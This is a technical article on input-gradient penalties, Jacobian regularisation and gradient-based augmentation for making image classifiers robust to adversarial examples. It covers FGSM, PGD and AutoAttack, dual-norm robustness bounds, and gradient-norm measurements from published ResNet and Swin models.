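# Input-gradient regularisation and Jacobian-based data augmentation for adversarial robustness

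## Adversarial examples, input gradients and the Jacobian

Input-gradient regularisation and gradient-based data augmentation are two families of methods for training classifiers that use the input gradient, the derivative that measures how a classifier's output changes when each input value changes slightly. Much of the work on them aims to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The changed image usually looks the same as the original to a person.

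Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network assign the image to that class. With changes too small to notice, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of pictures "ostrich". Random changes do far less damage. On handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters, and the input gradient supplies a direction.

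### One classifier and two limits on the attacker

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a publicly available ResNet-50 with standard training on 10,000 validation images. It classified 76.35% of them correctly without an attack (its clean accuracy) and 0.00% correctly under AutoAttack (its robust accuracy against that attack). AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, which in this test could change each input value by at most 4/255.

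That figure is the perturbation size, usually written ε (epsilon), and it is meaningful only with a specified norm. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry. Under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the attacker can therefore change every colour value of every pixel by up to four brightness steps out of 255. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

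L2 and L-infinity limits permit different attacks. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image with three colour channels has 150,528 input values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6.1. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses an L2 limit of 3 for ImageNet classifiers, which rules out that perturbation. The same L2 limit allows an attacker to change a single colour value from 0 to 1, which an L-infinity limit of 4/255 rules out.

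### Logits, loss and the chain rule

For an input x with d values, a classifier with K classes computes K scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training lowers a loss, in most of this literature the cross-entropy. With c as the correct class,

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

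The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, has d entries, one for each input value. Each of the K logits also has an input gradient, ∇z_i, with d entries. Stacking the logit gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J, a K × d matrix. For the ResNet-50, the loss gradient has 150,528 entries and the Jacobian has about 150 million, which suggests why the Jacobian takes more resources to work with. Some papers differentiate the probabilities instead of the logits. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) covers both cases.

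The chain rule joins these objects. An input value can affect the loss only by way of the logits, so it is enough to know how the loss responds to each logit. In the formula for L, the logarithm of the sum contributes p_i to the derivative with respect to z_i, and the term −z_c contributes −1 when i is the correct class. Let p be the vector of probabilities and y the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is then p − y, and

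∇L = Jᵀ(p − y)

In words, the loss gradient is the transposed Jacobian times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. Since the probabilities sum to one, the same expression regroups as

∇L = Σ_{i≠c} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_c)

In this form, each wrong class contributes the gradient of its score minus the correct class's score, weighted by the probability the classifier assigns to that wrong class.

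Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. The weights in the sum then add up to 0.001, so the loss gradient is at most a thousandth of the largest of those gradient differences. A confident correct prediction can therefore have a small loss gradient even when the Jacobian of the logits is large. Croce and Hein point out that the loss gradient can even round to exactly zero in computer arithmetic.

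The ResNet-50 measurements appear to contain a case of this. An attack that followed the loss gradient for ten steps failed on 0.25% of the images, or about 25. The L1 norm of the loss gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for all the images on which the first attack failed, so they were not robust. The first attack probably failed because the classifier's confidence was so high that there was almost no gradient to follow.

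### A linear example and the dual norm

A classifier with two inputs and two classes is enough to show how gradient size, margin and attack norm fit together. Let the correct logit exceed the other one by

g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b

and let this margin be 0.35 at the input in question. The decision changes when g reaches zero. The gradient of g is (3, −4) everywhere.

An L-infinity attacker with limit ε reduces the margin most by lowering x₁ by ε and raising x₂ by ε. The margin then falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.35/7 = 0.05. An L2 attacker reduces the margin most by moving directly against the gradient, whose Euclidean length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The margin falls by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.35/5 = 0.07 away. The L2 attacker's step is (−0.042, +0.056). Its larger entry exceeds 0.05, so an L-infinity attacker with ε = 0.05 could not take the same step.

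The divisors 7 and 5 are the L1 norm and the L2 norm of the same vector (3, −4). Each is the dual norm for its attack, that is, the norm that gives the largest first-order change an attack of size one can cause. L-infinity attacks go with the L1 norm of the gradient, and L2 attacks with the L2 norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove the general rule in a few lines. Hölder's inequality says that a perturbation δ cannot change w·x by more than the size of δ times the dual norm of w. To cancel a margin m, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of size at least

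m / (dual norm of w)

and some perturbation of exactly that size succeeds. With more than two classes, one computes this distance for each wrong class and takes the smallest.

For a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so the formula becomes an estimate. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the L2 version as the difference between two logits divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the estimate is exact as long as the boundary lies inside the linear region around the input. Croce and colleagues found that these regions are small after normal training.

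The choice of norm matters more as the number of inputs grows. In the example, the L1 norm is 1.4 times the L2 norm. With 150,528 weights of equal size, the ratio would be 388. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial examples on this effect. If the weights of a linear model have average magnitude m over n inputs, a change of ε in every input can shift the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even when the change in each pixel is too small to see.

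The same example also shows how confidence affects the gradients. Multiplying both logits by 20 changes the gradient of g to (60, −80) and the margin to 7, so the L-infinity distance is still 7/140 = 0.05. The predicted class stays the same for every input. However, the probability of the wrong class drops from 0.41 to 0.0009, and the loss gradient shrinks from (−1.24, 1.65) to (−0.055, 0.073). The Jacobian is now 20 times larger and the loss gradient about 23 times smaller, but an attacker has to cover the same distance.

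### Standard attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

FGSM moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the linear example, this is exactly the best L-infinity attack. In a network, it is the best attack on a linearised loss, which was often enough to cause errors. At ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An L2 variant divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so an attacker may do better by recomputing the gradient during the attack.

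Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller signed steps, computing a new loss gradient at each point and moving the result back to the nearest point within the allowed range after each step. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping every value that differs from the original by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from a random point near the image. On their hardened classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

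PGD still depends on a well-chosen step size and loss, and Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack to remove those choices. Three of its four attacks are white-box, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as having complete access to the model. Two of these are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third white-box attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth attack, Square Attack, is black-box and uses only the model's outputs to guide a random search. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full set. Across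 49 classifiers from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Such gaps often come from gradient masking, where gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples remain nearby. Attacks outside the set may still succeed where these four fail, so AutoAttack's figure is an upper estimate of true robustness.

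Adversarial training attacks each batch of images using the model's current weights, then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe it as minimising, over the weights, the largest loss that an attacker can reach within the perturbation limit. The attack approximates this largest loss. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM and weighted clean and altered images equally, which cut one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In the ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 63.99% of clean images correctly and 34.96% under AutoAttack, where the standard network classified none correctly. The average L1 norm of its loss gradient was 57, against 3,013 for the standard network.

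### The gradient as a quantity and as a direction

The last pair of numbers suggests a shortcut. If robust classifiers have small input gradients, one might train for small gradients directly and skip the attack. A gradient penalty does this by adding to the training loss a term that grows with the size of an input gradient or of the Jacobian. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimised

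L + λ‖∇L‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other methods penalise the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, or shape the gradient without shrinking it, for instance by pushing it to concentrate on the edges in an image. Minimising any such term takes double backpropagation, which means differentiating an input gradient again, this time with respect to the weights.

The choice of gradient in the penalty matters a good deal. In the linear example, multiplying the logits by 20 cuts the squared norm of the loss gradient by a factor of about 500 and raises that of the Jacobian by a factor of 400, but the classifier remains exactly as easy to attack. Neither norm measures robustness unless one also knows the margin.

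The other family of methods, gradient-based augmentation, uses the gradient as a direction. It adds training inputs made by moving existing ones along an input gradient or its sign. Each new input either keeps the original's label, on the assumption that so small a move cannot change what the picture shows, or gets its label from another model. The training step then treats it like any other data and needs no second derivative. However, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that with FGSM the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight update cannot take into account how the attack will change with the new weights. Adversarial training compensates by generating new examples at every step, whereas a method that generates them only once trains on the weak points of an earlier model.

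## Why small input gradients should make a classifier robust

Gradient penalties rest on a Taylor expansion of the loss. For an input x and a perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ + r(δ)

where r(δ) is the linearisation error, the part of the change that a straight-line approximation misses. By Hölder's inequality, the middle term is at most the size of δ times the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇L‖_* from here on. An attacker with perturbation size ε can therefore raise the loss by at most

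ε‖∇L(x)‖_* + max r(δ)

where the maximum runs over all perturbations of size ε or less. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the first-order part as a lemma: if the error is negligible, the best attack raises the loss by ε‖∇L‖_*. This limit holds for every attack of size ε, including attacks that never compute a gradient. If the error stays small, a classifier with smaller gradients should resist all of them better.

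### The estimate in numbers

Suppose the loss gradient for an ImageNet image has 150,528 entries with a mean absolute value of 0.001. Changing one input value by 4/255 then changes the loss by about 0.000016. But the gradient's L1 norm is about 150, so an L-infinity attacker who changes every value by 4/255 in the harmful direction can raise the loss by about 150 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4. That rise in cross-entropy cuts the correct class's probability more than tenfold, for example from 90% to about 8.5%.

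With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel. If all gradient entries had the same magnitude, the loss would typically change by about 0.006, smaller by a factor of √150,528 ≈ 388.

The error term can be large even for a simple classifier. In the two-input example of the previous section, the logit margin was 0.35 and an L-infinity attack of size 0.05 brought the input exactly to the decision boundary. The loss there is log 2 ≈ 0.693, up from 0.533, so the true rise is 0.160. The loss gradient has an L1 norm of 2.89, which gives a close estimate of 0.05 × 2.89 ≈ 0.145. If we multiply both logits by 20, the same attack still reaches the boundary and the loss rises by 0.692. But the L1 norm is then only 0.128, which gives an estimate of 0.006, more than a hundred times too low. Because the logits are linear in both cases, the whole error comes from the softmax and the logarithm.

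For a loss with bounded second derivatives, the estimate's error grows at most with the square of ε, while the first-order term grows in proportion to ε, so the estimate should work best for small attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks that shared one architecture. They trained the networks by several methods, including gradient penalties and training on attacked images, at varying strengths, and measured how often PGD could change the predicted class. When they plotted this rate against the average norm of the loss gradient, the networks fell close to a single curve, whichever training method was used. PGD takes several steps and does not depend on the loss being linear, so this is fair evidence that first-order effects dominated. However, the attack could change each value by only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a third of 4/255.

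### Gradient size and the number of inputs

The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the average size of the weights stays fixed, so an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Standard initialisation draws each weight with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. For a single unit with d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d. The L1 norm of the gradient is therefore about d × 1/√d = √d, and the effect of an L-infinity attack grows with √d. The weights would have to shrink like 1/d to keep that effect constant.

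The same growth appears for L2 attacks in a fair comparison, where the L2 limit allows the same change per pixel at every image size. That limit has to grow like √d. The L2 norm of the unit's gradient stays constant, so the product of the two also grows like √d.

In a deep network, the gradient of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all paths through active units, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Adding units creates more paths, but the initialisation also makes their weights smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that these two effects cancel exactly in fully connected and convolutional feedforward ReLU networks. The L2 norm of a logit's gradient therefore does not depend on the input dimension d, and the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows like √d.

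The proof assumes that weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, that different layers are independent, and that each ReLU blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights. Random initialisation meets the conditions on the weights, but training breaks them. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50. Starting with smaller weights is not a practical way around the result, because the signal would shrink towards zero in a deep network and training would fail.

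Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether this growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks of similar structure and equal parameter count at each size. From the smallest size to the largest, the number of inputs d rises 64-fold and √d eightfold. The average L1 norm of the trained networks' loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to attack, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Copied pixels add no information and make the images no harder to tell apart, so the growth must come from the networks rather than the data.

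A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, 49 times fewer than the 224 × 224 image in the ImageNet example. If the gradient's L1 norm scales with √d, it would be seven times smaller for the smaller image, about 21.5 instead of 150. An attack with ε = 4/255 would then raise the loss by about 0.34 instead of 2.4.

In the same experiment, adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on size and, at high strengths, removed it. Accuracy began to fall at roughly the strength where the dependence disappeared. The attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a twentieth of 4/255. As training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the gap between them grew like √d. Lowering gradients on training images therefore does not guarantee small gradients on new ones.

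### From an estimate to a bound

To turn the first-order estimate into a guarantee, one has to limit the linearisation error. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive two lower bounds on the size of a successful attack. They replace the cross-entropy by a loss that shows directly whether the prediction is right:

ℓ(x) = max_{i≠c} f_i(x) − f_c(x)

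Here f_i is the probability the model gives to class i, and c is the correct class. This loss is negative for a correct prediction and zero at the decision boundary, so the loss gap is the amount by which the loss must rise to reach zero. If the correct class has probability 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the gap is 0.5.

The first bound uses the Lipschitz constant of ℓ, which is the largest dual norm its gradient has at any input. No perturbation of size s can raise the loss by more than s times this constant, so a successful attack must have a size of at least

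loss gap / Lipschitz constant

One steep place anywhere in the input space weakens the bound for every image. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman measured an average L2 gradient norm of 3.05 and a maximum of 122. With that maximum as the constant, a gap of 0.5 guarantees an L2 distance of only 0.004, whereas the average norm would suggest about 0.16. In their tests with L-infinity attacks, the bound could not rule out a 100% error rate at any perturbation size.

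The second bound uses the gradient at the image itself and accounts for the error separately. The modulus of continuity ω(ε) is the most by which the true loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size ε. An attack of size ε raises the loss by at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* + ω(ε). If this does not exceed the gap, no smaller attack can succeed. Rearranged, the condition is

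(loss gap − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* ≥ ε

With a loss gap of 0.5, a gradient norm of 20 and a linearisation error of 0.1, the left side is (0.5 − 0.1)/20 = 0.02. This is more than 4/255 ≈ 0.0157, so the image is safe at that perturbation size. With an error of 0.3, the left side drops to 0.01 and the guarantee fails, although the gradient norm is unchanged. The guarantee holds for errors up to about 0.186. Beyond that, the bound cannot rule out an adversarial example, but one may not exist. The result of 0.02 also does not guarantee that the image is safe at ε = 0.02, because the error may be larger there than at 4/255.

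Since ω(ε) is a maximum over all inputs, it can also make the bound useless for images where the loss is nearly linear. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman put ω at 1.80 for L2 perturbations of size 0.5. The loss gap is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the bound could not guarantee robustness for any image at that perturbation size. ReLU networks are a particular worry, because a small gradient in one linear region is weak evidence about the gradient in the next. Later methods try to reduce this error directly by limiting curvature.

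Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant or ω exactly except for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated both by sampling. They recorded the largest values in batches of data, fitted an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and took a high value from that distribution as the estimate. Their reported bounds are therefore heuristic, and some were wrong, because actual attacks produced error rates above them. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty, the second bound put the error rate under L-infinity attacks of size 8/255 at no more than 55.3%, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%. For a network with a weaker penalty, the bound at 2/255 was 19.4% and the error rate under attack was 24.9%.

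### The margin and the logit gradients

A similar bound holds for logits and avoids the softmax's distortion. The estimate from the previous section divides the logit margin by the dual norm of the gradient difference. It uses only the gradients at x, which may grow on the way to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtain a guarantee by using the largest gradient difference in a neighbourhood of x.

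Let B(x, R) be the set of points within distance R of x. For each wrong class j, compute

(z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / max_{u in B(x,R)} ‖∇z_c(u) − ∇z_j(u)‖_*

and take the smallest result over the wrong classes. No perturbation smaller than both this number and R can change the prediction.

The proof bounds how much the margin can change along the straight line from x to x + δ. The change is the integral of the gradient difference's inner product with δ. By Hölder's inequality, it is at most the norm of δ times the largest dual norm of the gradient difference on that line. A perturbation that closes the margin must therefore be at least as large as the margin at x divided by the largest dual norm within R of x. Since that maximum covers only points within R, the guarantee does not extend beyond R.

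A larger R raises the cap on the guarantee, but it can also increase the largest gradient difference, which lowers the fraction. Suppose the margin is 2 and the largest gradient difference within R = 0.03 is 50. The fraction is 2/50 = 0.04, so R limits the guarantee to 0.03. If the largest difference within R = 0.05 is 80, the fraction is 0.025, and so is the guarantee. The theorem holds for any R, so one can choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

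For linear classifiers, the gradients are the same everywhere and the bound is exact. For other classifiers, the hard part is finding the maximum over the neighbourhood. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper limits on this maximum for L2 attacks on kernel classifiers and on networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem requires logits with continuous derivatives, so they used a smooth approximation to the ReLU. They calculated the limits rather than estimating them by sampling, so the guarantees are real, but the computation required grows rapidly with additional layers. Their local limits were up to eight times smaller than those from global Lipschitz constants, which made the guarantees correspondingly larger.

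Exact Lipschitz constants are impractical to compute for larger models. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. They show that if a network changes distances by at most a factor K near an input, and a classifier on top of it tolerates changes of size s in the network's output, the whole model tolerates input changes of size s/K. Their training method checks the factor only at randomly sampled points, so they too describe the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified.

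The logit bound contains the difference between two logit gradients. This difference is small if all the logit gradients are small, but it can also be small when they are large. For example, adding the same function of the input to every logit can make the Jacobian arbitrarily large without changing the probabilities or the margins. A penalty on the whole Jacobian therefore also penalises the part shared by all the logits, which has no effect on robustness.

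### Smaller gradients with the same margin

Both kinds of bound are fractions, so a smaller denominator helps only if the numerator stays large. Dividing every logit by 10 divides both the margin and the Jacobian by 10, so the distance to the boundary stays the same, as it does when the logits are multiplied by 20. In the two-input example, dividing by 10 reduces the L1 norm of the loss gradient from 2.89 to 0.34 without making the classifier more robust. Cross-entropy penalises such scaling, rising from 0.533 to 0.676 as the classifier loses confidence. But if the weight on the gradient penalty is large enough, shrinking the logits can still lower the combined training loss.

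Finlay and Oberman use the same reasoning to explain why some earlier defences failed. Defensive distillation changes the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Raising it shrinks the gradients but makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the loss gap shrinks too. As it is lowered towards zero, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. The guaranteed distance goes to zero in both cases.

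A useful reduction in the gradient would remove the parts that contribute nothing to the margin. Suppose a linear classifier without offsets has margin w·x, with w = (5, 0) and input x = (0.6, 0.8). The margin is 3, the L2 norm of its gradient is 5, and the L2 distance to the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6. The vector w is the sum of (1.8, 2.4), which points along x, and (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to x. The second part adds nothing to the margin at x, but an attacker can exploit it. Without it, the margin is still 3, but the gradient norm drops to 3 and the distance to the boundary rises to 1.

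Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They write a classifier's output at x as J_x x + b_x, where J_x is the Jacobian and b_x is an offset. They call the classifier normal-aligned if every row of the Jacobian at each training input is a multiple of that input, so that the logit gradients there have no component orthogonal to the input.

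In their first theorem, Walker and colleagues prove that normal-aligned classifiers minimise the training loss under a limit on the combined size of the Jacobian and the offset at each training input. The theorem requires a convex, differentiable loss and a sparse dataset, meaning one where normal-aligned classifiers of the chosen type can change the loss on any one example without affecting the others. Sparsity is more plausible for scarce data or for discrete problems such as modular addition than for densely sampled images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, alignment weakened as they increased data augmentation.

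The second theorem says that these classifiers have the greatest possible local robustness. It concerns L2 distances, and it replaces the classifier around x by the linear model with the same Jacobian and offset. It compares only linear models that classify x correctly and satisfy, for every wrong class j,

|b_c − b_j| / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖₂ ≤ λ

for a fixed λ. Within this set, the distance to the boundary is at most ‖x‖₂ + λ. To reach the maximum, the gradient differences must point along x and the offset must contribute its full λ. The classifier in the first theorem has a ratio of 1/‖x‖₂, so it reaches the maximum only if λ has that value.

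With no offset, the distance would be ‖x‖₂, and the attacker would have to erase the entire image. In a real network, the perturbed image will usually leave the linear region long before that, so the theorem gives this distance only for the local linear model. The theorem also does not hold for L-infinity attacks. In the example with x = (0.6, 0.8), the aligned vector (1.8, 2.4) gives an L-infinity distance of 3/4.2 ≈ 0.71, whereas (0, 3.75) has the same margin and gives a larger distance of 0.8.

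The limit on the ratio excludes classifiers whose Jacobian is zero. Without it, the most robust linear model would be a constant one, which no attack can change. As Khan and colleagues note, a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is useless for prediction. A ReLU network can have a zero Jacobian at every training input without being constant everywhere, since its output may still differ between regions. Walker and colleagues argue that accuracy suffers even then. With a zero Jacobian, the logits equal the offset and the margin is just a difference between two offset entries. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits the size of the offset. Let B be this limit on its L2 norm. The margin can then be no larger than √2·B, and a larger margin γ requires

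‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖₂ ≥ (γ − √2·B) / ‖x‖₂

The step from a small margin to poor accuracy is less rigorous, because it relies on large margins being generally associated with good classifiers. Walker and colleagues therefore tested it on 1,000 handwritten digits, combining adversarial training, weight decay and a penalty on the Jacobian. With weak penalties, the Jacobian norms grew during training. Only strong penalties brought the Jacobians near zero, and the network's performance then dropped severely.

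### Gradient norms of public models

Published robust models have much smaller loss gradients than standard ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared pairs of Swin Transformers, image classifiers that process a picture in patches, on the same 10,000 ImageNet images they used for the ResNet-50. The loss gradient of the base model, Swin-B, had an average L1 norm of 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training.

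| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, L-infinity, 4/255) | Average L1 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, standard | 84.84% | 0.00% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 |
| Swin-L, standard | 86.13% | 0.00% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 |

Finlay and Oberman found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with their own loss. The average L2 norm of the loss gradient was 3.05 for an undefended network and 0.40 for one trained adversarially at 8/255. Among standard models, however, moderate differences in the norm had no visible effect on robustness at 4/255. The standard Swin-L had a norm 38% lower than the standard Swin-B, but AutoAttack defeated both on every image.

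The norm also varies between images within one model. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, it averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on the rest. This difference is hard to interpret because the second group includes images that the model had already misclassified without an attack. Judging by the accuracy figures, these made up more than half of the group. On a misclassified image, the predicted probabilities are far from the one-hot label, which tends to make the loss gradient large regardless of the Jacobian.

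These comparisons are correlational, so they do not show that lowering the gradient norm causes robustness. Adversarial training changes the whole network, and smaller gradients could be a by-product of whatever makes it robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ask whether the gradient properties of robust models contribute to robustness or merely accompany it. Answering this requires training networks explicitly to reduce the gradient norm and then attacking them.

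## Penalising the gradient of the loss

The most direct way to train a classifier for small input gradients is to add the gradient's size to the training loss. For each training image, the optimiser then minimises

L + λ‖∇L‖_*

where L is again the cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions square the norm. The method needs no adversarial examples, and the finished classifier runs like any other, so the whole defence lies in the weights.

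### One training step

1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, which gives ∇L for every image. Keep a record of each operation in this calculation.
3. Take the norm of each image's gradient, multiply the average by λ and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate this sum with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights.

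Step 4 uses double backpropagation. The gradient from step 2 depends on the weights, so the software has to differentiate through the backward pass as well as the forward one. The result contains second derivatives, which measure how the loss's sensitivity to a pixel changes when a weight changes.

The two-input classifier from the earlier sections has margin g = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b. With x = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0.85, the margin is 0.35 as before, and the probability of the wrong class is 0.413. The L1 norm of the loss gradient is that probability times the L1 norm of the weights, 0.413 × 7 ≈ 2.89. Training can reduce this product by shrinking the weights or by making the wrong class less probable, and the derivative of the penalty has one term for each.

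The cross-entropy has a derivative of −0.207 with respect to each weight, so gradient descent on it raises the weights, 3 and −4, by the same amount. With λ = 0.05, the penalty adds −0.022 to the first derivative and −0.063 to the second, so the weight of −4 moves towards zero faster than the weight of 3 moves away from it. After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, the L-infinity distance to the decision boundary grows from 0.05 to 0.0607. Without the penalty it would grow to 0.0589, so most of the gain in this step comes from the cross-entropy.

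The penalty has almost no effect on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, because their loss gradients are tiny even if the weights are large.

### Which norm to penalise

Whether to penalise the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient depends on the attack. Suppose one image has a loss gradient with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere, and another has a gradient with 100 entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Both gradients have an L2 norm of 10, so an L2 attack of size 0.01 raises either loss by about 0.1. Their L1 norms are 10 and 100, so an L-infinity attack of size 0.01 raises the first loss by about 0.1 and the second by about 1. An L2 penalty is the same for both images, even though the L-infinity attack raises the second loss ten times as much.

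Whether to square the norm depends on how one models the attacker's limit. An attacker with a fixed limit ε can raise the loss by ε‖∇L‖_* to first order. Adding the unsquared norm to the loss with weight λ = ε therefore approximates the loss that adversarial training minimises.

Finlay and Oberman derive the squared norm from a different attacker, who may use a perturbation of any size s but pays a cost of s²/(2δ) for it. If the loss is nearly linear, the attacker gains s‖∇L‖_* and does best at s = δ‖∇L‖_*. The gain minus the cost is then

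(δ/2)‖∇L‖_*²

With δ = 0.001 and a gradient norm of 20, the attacker chooses a perturbation of size 0.02, which raises the loss by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If the gradient norm doubles to 40, the best perturbation doubles in size and the net gain quadruples to 0.8. Finlay and Oberman prefer this attacker because one with a fixed limit on perturbation size can miss an adversarial example just outside that limit.

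Finlay and Oberman also allow for curvature. If C is the largest curvature of the loss at any input and δ < 1/C, the attacker's net gain is at most (λ/2)‖∇L‖_*², where λ = δ/(1 − δC). With δ = 0.001 and C = 500, the curvature doubles λ from 0.001 to 0.002. The bound grows quickly as δC approaches 1, where it breaks down. In practice nobody computes C, and researchers choose λ by experiment. The proof also requires a model with continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks do not have, and the CIFAR-10 networks they went on to train used ReLUs.

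The squared form also concentrates training on the images with the largest gradients. The derivative of a squared norm is proportional to the norm itself, so an image with a gradient norm of 300 influences the weights about 100 times as strongly as one with a norm of 3. The plain norm lacks this factor, so its influence does not weaken as gradients become small, as the squared form's does.

### From generalisation to adversarial examples

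Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991 and published a journal version in 1992, more than twenty years before the term "adversarial examples" existed. They wanted networks to perform better on new data. According to Ross and Doshi-Velez, Drucker and LeCun minimised a quadratic loss together with its rate of change with respect to the input features.

In 2015, Lyu, Huang and Liang proposed a family of gradient penalties designed to counter adversarial examples. Two years later, Ross and Doshi-Velez used double backpropagation as a defence, replacing the quadratic loss with cross-entropy and penalising the squared L2 norm of the gradient. They tested it on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). Their classifier had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected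 layer.

They compared four versions of this network: one with no defence, one with defensive distillation, one trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images with ε = 0.3, and one with the gradient penalty. They chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on FGSM images made from another model while keeping clean accuracy to at least 97% of its usual level.

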